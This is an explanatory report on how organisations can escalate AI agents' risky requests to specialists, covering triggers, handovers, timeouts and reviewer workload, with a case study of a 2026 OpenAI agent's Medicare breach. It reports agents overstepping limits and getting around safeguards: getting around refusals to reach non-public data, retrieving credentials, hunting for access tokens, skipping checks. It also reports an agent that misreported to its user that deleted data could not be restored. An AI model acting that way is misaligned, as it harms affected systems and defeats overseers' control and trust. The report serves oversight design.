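*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an agent should escalate if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. The last two are good conditions for a rule because checking them doesn't require estimating a probability.

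A trigger should remove one of the approver's options, so that they can no longer allow the request alone. They can refuse it and ask for a safer route, or escalate it if the task really needs that action. A company could start with requests that do any of the following:

- grant an administrator role, or more access than the task needs
- send internal data outside the company or make it public
- permanently delete or overwrite live data
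- affect another team's work, or more than a set number of files, accounts or machines
- get around a failed check, a refusal or a lack of access
- spend more than a set amount
- make a change that the approver can't explain, even after looking it up

Some of these are close to the checkpoints that IMDA recommends. The list would have caught the billing role, the public report and the attack on the training jobs, while `rm -rf node_modules` would normally pass without escalation. The company should also work out how many requests each trigger will send to specialists, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends, and adjust the limits if the specialists can't handle that many.

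The trigger for requests that get around an obstacle covers three of the incidents at Anthropic: the search for access tokens, the skipped check and the public report. It's the hardest trigger to apply, because the approver has to know what happened just before the request. Approval software could help by showing the last failure or refusal next to the command.

No list of triggers will catch everything. For example, nothing in the words `make clean` matches a trigger. Until the approver has read the Makefile, the command should count as a change they can't explain, but someone who has run it hundreds of times may not realise that they don't know what it deletes.

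## How escalation to security and other specialists is organised

A trigger stops an approver from allowing a request alone. To get the request to someone who can decide it, the company also needs a way to hold the action, a specialist reviewer who will answer, and a record of the decision. Without these, escalating mostly causes delay, and approvers may well go back to clicking yes.

### One request from start to finish

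Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped the command that would have killed processes on roughly 2,000 pods. In an invented version of the case, an engineer who has asked an agent to clear some frozen processes sees that the command would affect far more than those and clicks "escalate".

The program around the agent holds the command. It also has to hold the deletions the agent has queued, because they would end training jobs even if the first command never ran. The agent can keep reading logs in the meantime, but it can't change anything on the cluster, because it might otherwise delete the same pods a few at a time with commands too small to trigger an escalation.

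The software sends the case to whoever is on duty for the cluster. The engineer shouldn't choose who gets it, because they would be tempted to pick a colleague who always says yes.

The specialist sees the exact command, the engineer's original instruction and a list of the pods the command matches. The list, which comes from the cluster itself, shows that only 11 pods contain frozen processes. The specialist refuses the command, cancels the queued deletions and says the agent may restart those 11. The restart is a new request and needs its own approval, because the agent could get that command wrong too.

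If the specialist had allowed the original command, the program would have needed to recheck the list of matching pods just before running the command. A pattern that matches 11 pods at two o'clock might match 40 at three, so the system may have changed by the time a specialist decides.

The agent receives the refusal, the reason and the new limit. The engineer needs the same information, because they will probably see the agent's next request and have to judge whether it complies with the decision.

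AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends logging every decision with the reviewer's identity, their reason and the time. Keeping a copy of the evidence would also help, because without it an auditor who finds a bad decision can't tell whether the specialist misjudged the case or never saw the list of pods.

Finally, somebody updates the rules, a step that is easy to skip once the problem has gone away. For example, the cluster team might require escalation for any agent command that affects more than 20 pods. One bad case is enough to justify a limit like that, since a mistaken limit mostly causes delays. A new standing permission should wait until several similar requests have turned out to be harmless.

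### What the handover should contain

A specialist usually knows nothing about the task when the case arrives, so the handover must include what the first approver knew. Most of this information can come from sources other than the agent.

| What the specialist needs | Where to get it |
|---|---|
| The exact action, with all its targets and values | The call that the program is holding |
| The task | The user's own words |
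| The systems and people affected | The system itself, or its owner |
| The agent's identity and permissions | The company's access controls |
| The preceding steps, including errors and refusals | The program's log |
| A way to undo the action | The system's documentation and a tested backup |
| The reason for escalating | The first approver |

AWS's version of this list has the action description, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history. It doesn't separately include the user's request or the agent's permissions, and a specialist would need both of these to notice that the billing role gave too much access.

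The specialist should look at the other evidence before reading the agent's reasoning or any impact assessment it wrote, since both may repeat the agent's mistakes.

A specialist with 15 minutes for a case can't check everything independently. They should spend most of that time on the action's targets, its permissions and how to undo it, because an error in any of these could turn a small mistake into a large one. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that the deleted data couldn't be restored. Wrongly saying that a working backup existed would do more harm, because someone might then approve a deletion.

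The approver can save the specialist a lot of time by asking a precise question. If the approver only asks "Is this OK?", the specialist has to work out what the worry is. A question like "The task only needs to read bills. Does this role allow more than that?" might take a minute to answer.

Handing a case to a specialist can also expose secrets. If a command contains a password, the software should hide the password before the case goes into a queue that a dozen people can read. The specialist needs to know which account the password opens, but can judge the request without seeing it.

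### Who gets which request

An approver shouldn't have to work out the company's structure while an agent is waiting. A short table, built into the approval software, can do most of the routing:

| What the request involves | Who decides | What they have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, wider privileges or data leaving the organisation | Security | Whether the task needs this access, and how an attacker could use it |
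| Personal data | Privacy | Whether the company may use the data for this purpose |
| A change to a production system | The system's owner | Whether the change is safe now, and how to reverse it |
| Signs that the agent is evading limits | Incident response, the people who contain security failures | Whether to stop the agent, and what it has already done |

Some requests belong in more than one row. If an agent wants to send customer records to a supplier, the security team can judge whether the transfer is safe, and the privacy team can judge whether it is lawful. The software should ask both teams at once and require both to approve. One team should be responsible for sending the answer, because otherwise each may assume the other has sent it.

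Signs of evasion should take priority over the other rows. When an agent retries a failed deployment with an option that skips the check, the request looks like an ordinary production change. The system's owner could judge whether the code is safe to release, but might not ask what else the agent has tried, which incident responders would ask first.

Still, agents often try another method after an error, and most of the time this is probably harmless. A company that sent every such case to incident response would soon exhaust the team. It could send only the cases where an agent gets around an explicit refusal or uses access that nobody gave it, and let approvers refuse the rest.

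In a company of ten people, the same person may be responsible for security and every production system, and there may be nobody who knows much about privacy law. Such a company can use the table as a list of questions. For questions nobody on staff can answer, it can name an outside adviser and hold the request until the adviser replies.

### Advice and vetoes

A specialist's role is advisory when the first approver still has the authority to decide. For example, a developer might ask security whether an outside package looks safe to try in a test project that contains no secrets. The developer can reasonably ignore a lukewarm answer, because they would bear most of the consequences.

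The specialist needs a veto when the harm would fall on other people or systems, or when a company rule reserves the decision for the specialist. Every request that triggers escalation meets at least one of these conditions.

A specialist with a veto can block an action but can't approve it alone. Security might find that a role is safe to grant, while the finance manager knows that the task no longer needs it. The action should run only if both agree.

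The software has to enforce the specialist's veto, for example through a deny rule in the administrators' settings. If the user could still approve the action at an ordinary prompt, the veto would not be binding.

Sometimes a company will want to overrule a specialist, perhaps because a customer will leave unless the company sends some data today. It can let a named senior person overrule the specialist, in writing and before the action runs. That person shouldn't be the one whose deadline is at stake, and they can't waive a legal prohibition.

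### When nobody answers

Specialists sleep, sit in meetings and fall ill, so every escalated request needs a deadline and a default for when the deadline passes.

AWS gives different advice on approval timeouts for an agent's actions and for changes to the agent itself, such as new wording in its instructions or a new tool. If a request to approve an action times out, AWS recommends sending it to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For changes to the agent, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval after a timeout if the change is low-risk, and sends higher-risk changes to a backup approver. Automated tests run before any person sees a change, and the company should already have tested a way to reverse it.

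Under those conditions, automatically approving a minor wording change seems fine. The need for such approval may not come up often, because in AWS's scheme the lowest-risk changes need only automated tests.

Copying that default for escalated actions would be a mistake, because the first approver had no authority to approve the action and a specialist's silence is no evidence that it is safe. Suppose specialists stop 90% of the dangerous requests they examine, but a fifth of all cases time out. The company then stops 72% of the dangerous requests that approvers escalate if a timeout means approval, and 92% if it means refusal. Refusing on timeout also blocks a fifth of the harmless requests, at least until someone tries again.

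Under Singapore's framework, the company also blocks an action when nobody can reach the supervisor. It can either hold the request or refuse it. Holding suits an action that will still make sense tomorrow, such as deleting expired records. Refusing is better if the agent could find a safer way to do the task, or if the system is likely to change during the wait.

Blocking an agent's action is sometimes more dangerous than allowing it. If an agent monitoring a server finds someone copying data from it at three in the morning and asks to disconnect the server, a refusal lets the theft continue. The company should decide how to handle such cases in advance, for example by letting the agent disconnect that server and wake the person on duty. A narrow standing permission that a qualified person has considered is much safer than automatically approving any request that nobody answers.

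### How many cases can specialists handle?

Imagine a company whose agents make 1,000 requests a day, one of them dangerous. Approvers escalate 80% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones, and a specialist spends 15 minutes on each case. On an average day:

cases = 1 × 0.80 + 999 × 0.02 ≈ 21

specialist time = 21 × 15 minutes ≈ 5.2 hours

Only 0.8 of those 21 cases is dangerous, or about 1 in 26. The results change quickly if approvers escalate more of the harmless requests:

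| Harmless requests escalated | Cases a day | Specialist hours a day | Dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 2.7 | 1 in 13 |
| 2% | 21 | 5.2 | 1 in 26 |
| 5% | 51 | 12.7 | 1 in 63 |
| 10% | 101 | 25.2 | 1 in 126 |

Almost all the specialists' work comes from harmless requests. Escalating every dangerous request instead of 80% would give them only one extra case every five days, but if approvers became slightly more nervous and escalated 5% of harmless requests instead of 2%, the specialists' workload would more than double.

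One specialist who does nothing else can finish 32 cases in an eight-hour day. At the 5% rate, about 19 cases would be left over each day, and after a five-day week the backlog would be about 94 cases, or nearly three days' work. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would reveal the backlog by the second day.

In practice, the specialist would probably speed up. Getting through 51 cases in the 5.2 hours that 21 used to take would leave about six minutes for each. The specialist would also see 62 harmless cases for every dangerous one, so approval fatigue could set in as it does with ordinary approvers.

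More escalation can therefore make the company less safe. Suppose approvers escalate 80% of dangerous requests and the specialist stops 90% of those, so the company stops 72% of all dangerous requests. After a scare, approvers escalate 90% of dangerous requests but also 5% of harmless ones. The specialist is now rushed and stops only 60% of the dangerous requests that arrive, so the company stops only 54% overall. The extra escalation helps only if the specialist's rate stays above 80%, which the company can check with seeded tests.

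These figures are invented, and 15 minutes is only an average. A question about a familiar package may take two minutes, while one about the pods could take an hour.

A company has cheaper ways to reduce its specialists' workload than hiring more of them. AWS suggests having software filter out actions that break a clear policy, so that people see only the ambiguous ones. Approvers can also refuse more requests and ask the agent for a safer alternative. The company can look for repeated false alarms as well. If half of them come from one harmless nightly job, a narrow standing permission for that job would cut the specialist's daily workload from 5.2 hours to 2.7.

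### What security teams' experience adds

Many large organisations already have a similar arrangement in their security operations centres, the teams that watch computer systems for signs of attack. In a tiered centre, junior analysts sort the alerts and pass the suspicious ones to more experienced colleagues. Here too, when attacks are rare enough, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, and the senior analysts never see an attack that a junior has dismissed.

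An Australian audit suggests that organisations can have a system for sorting alerts and still handle the later steps badly. In 2024, ANAO, the national audit office, examined how two government agencies managed security incidents: Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and AUSTRAC, which works against financial crime. According to FST Media's *National audit exposes cyber security failings among Govt entities*, both had software for collecting alerts and a formal way to prioritise them, but both fell short in documenting threats and incidents. The recommendations included clearer responsibilities and time limits for investigations.

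The agencies also fell short in testing and securing their backups. This matters for approvals because "restore from backup" is a common answer to how someone would undo a deletion, and that answer is unreliable if the backups were last tested years ago.

ANAO also reports that 82% of non-corporate Commonwealth entities, a category that includes government departments, said they had an incident response plan. The entities assessed themselves, and having a plan doesn't guarantee that a message will reach the right person. None of these findings measure how many alerts were false or how many attacks the analysts missed, so they are better evidence about records and handovers than about fatigue.

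### The Medicare portal

Escalation happens before an action runs, so that somebody can decide whether to allow it. An incident report comes afterwards, so that the people affected can limit the damage and check for more. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare website, and the report took almost three months.

OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, says the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into the non-public part of Medicare's statistics service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the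 model had accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
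| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | Almost 36 hours |
| 15 September | Its security team confirms the vulnerability | 4 days |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out | About 4 days |

The public heard about the breach on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

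Those blocks should have triggered escalation. Before it turned to Medicare, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. A program that held an agent's next action after repeated refusals could have sent the case to incident response before the agent accessed the Medicare files. There were too many actions for people to approve each one. OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, so a program would have had to find the few that needed a person's attention.

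OpenAI discovered the breach only because a July breach at another AI company, Hugging Face, led OpenAI to review older activity. The delay until 12 August was therefore a failure of detection. The next four weeks are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team had already documented the breach.

The email contained much of what a good handover should include. It explained what the model had done, and OpenAI offered evidence and a briefing. But the email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia has a security operations centre that runs around the clock, yet its staff found the email in what they called a daily sweep of that inbox. This was almost 36 hours after it arrived, although a sweep at the same time every day would have found it within 24 hours.

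OpenAI could have prevented this by phoning when nobody replied, and Services Australia could have prevented it by having the inbox alert someone on duty. Inside a company, too, an approver hasn't handed a case over to a specialist until the specialist accepts it, so the software should keep looking for a specialist until one does.

The email was also wrong, or at least out of date, about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the later statement lists them among the things the model retrieved. A recipient who trusted the email might have seen no need to replace any passwords. An early report should separate what the sender has ruled out from what it hasn't yet checked.

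An escalated request can also turn into an incident. Suppose a specialist refuses an agent's request to use an access key, then finds in the log that the agent used the same key yesterday. Refusing today's request doesn't address yesterday's use, so incident response has to find out what the agent did with the key, and somebody has to tell the affected system's owner. The company should decide beforehand who will notify the owner, because the team whose agent caused the problem will be tempted to wait until it has a complete explanation.

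### What AI laboratories disclose

AI laboratories seem to publish much less about their escalation procedures than about their automated reviewers. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breaches and for its response, and promises to help develop ways for AI companies and governments to disclose such incidents.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly, because it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company is also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

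According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), Kwon said that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. But it isn't clear who watches for this, how quickly they have to act, or who can restart the training.

Companies have so far decided for themselves whether to report such an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to Australia's parliament in October but said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report by ČT24 that draws on Reuters. The parliamentary inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The government would then no longer depend entirely on companies choosing to notify it.

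On 10 November, the Australian government said it would make immediate reporting mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review behind that announcement recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, without creating a duty or setting a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to bring an AI law to parliament in 2027.
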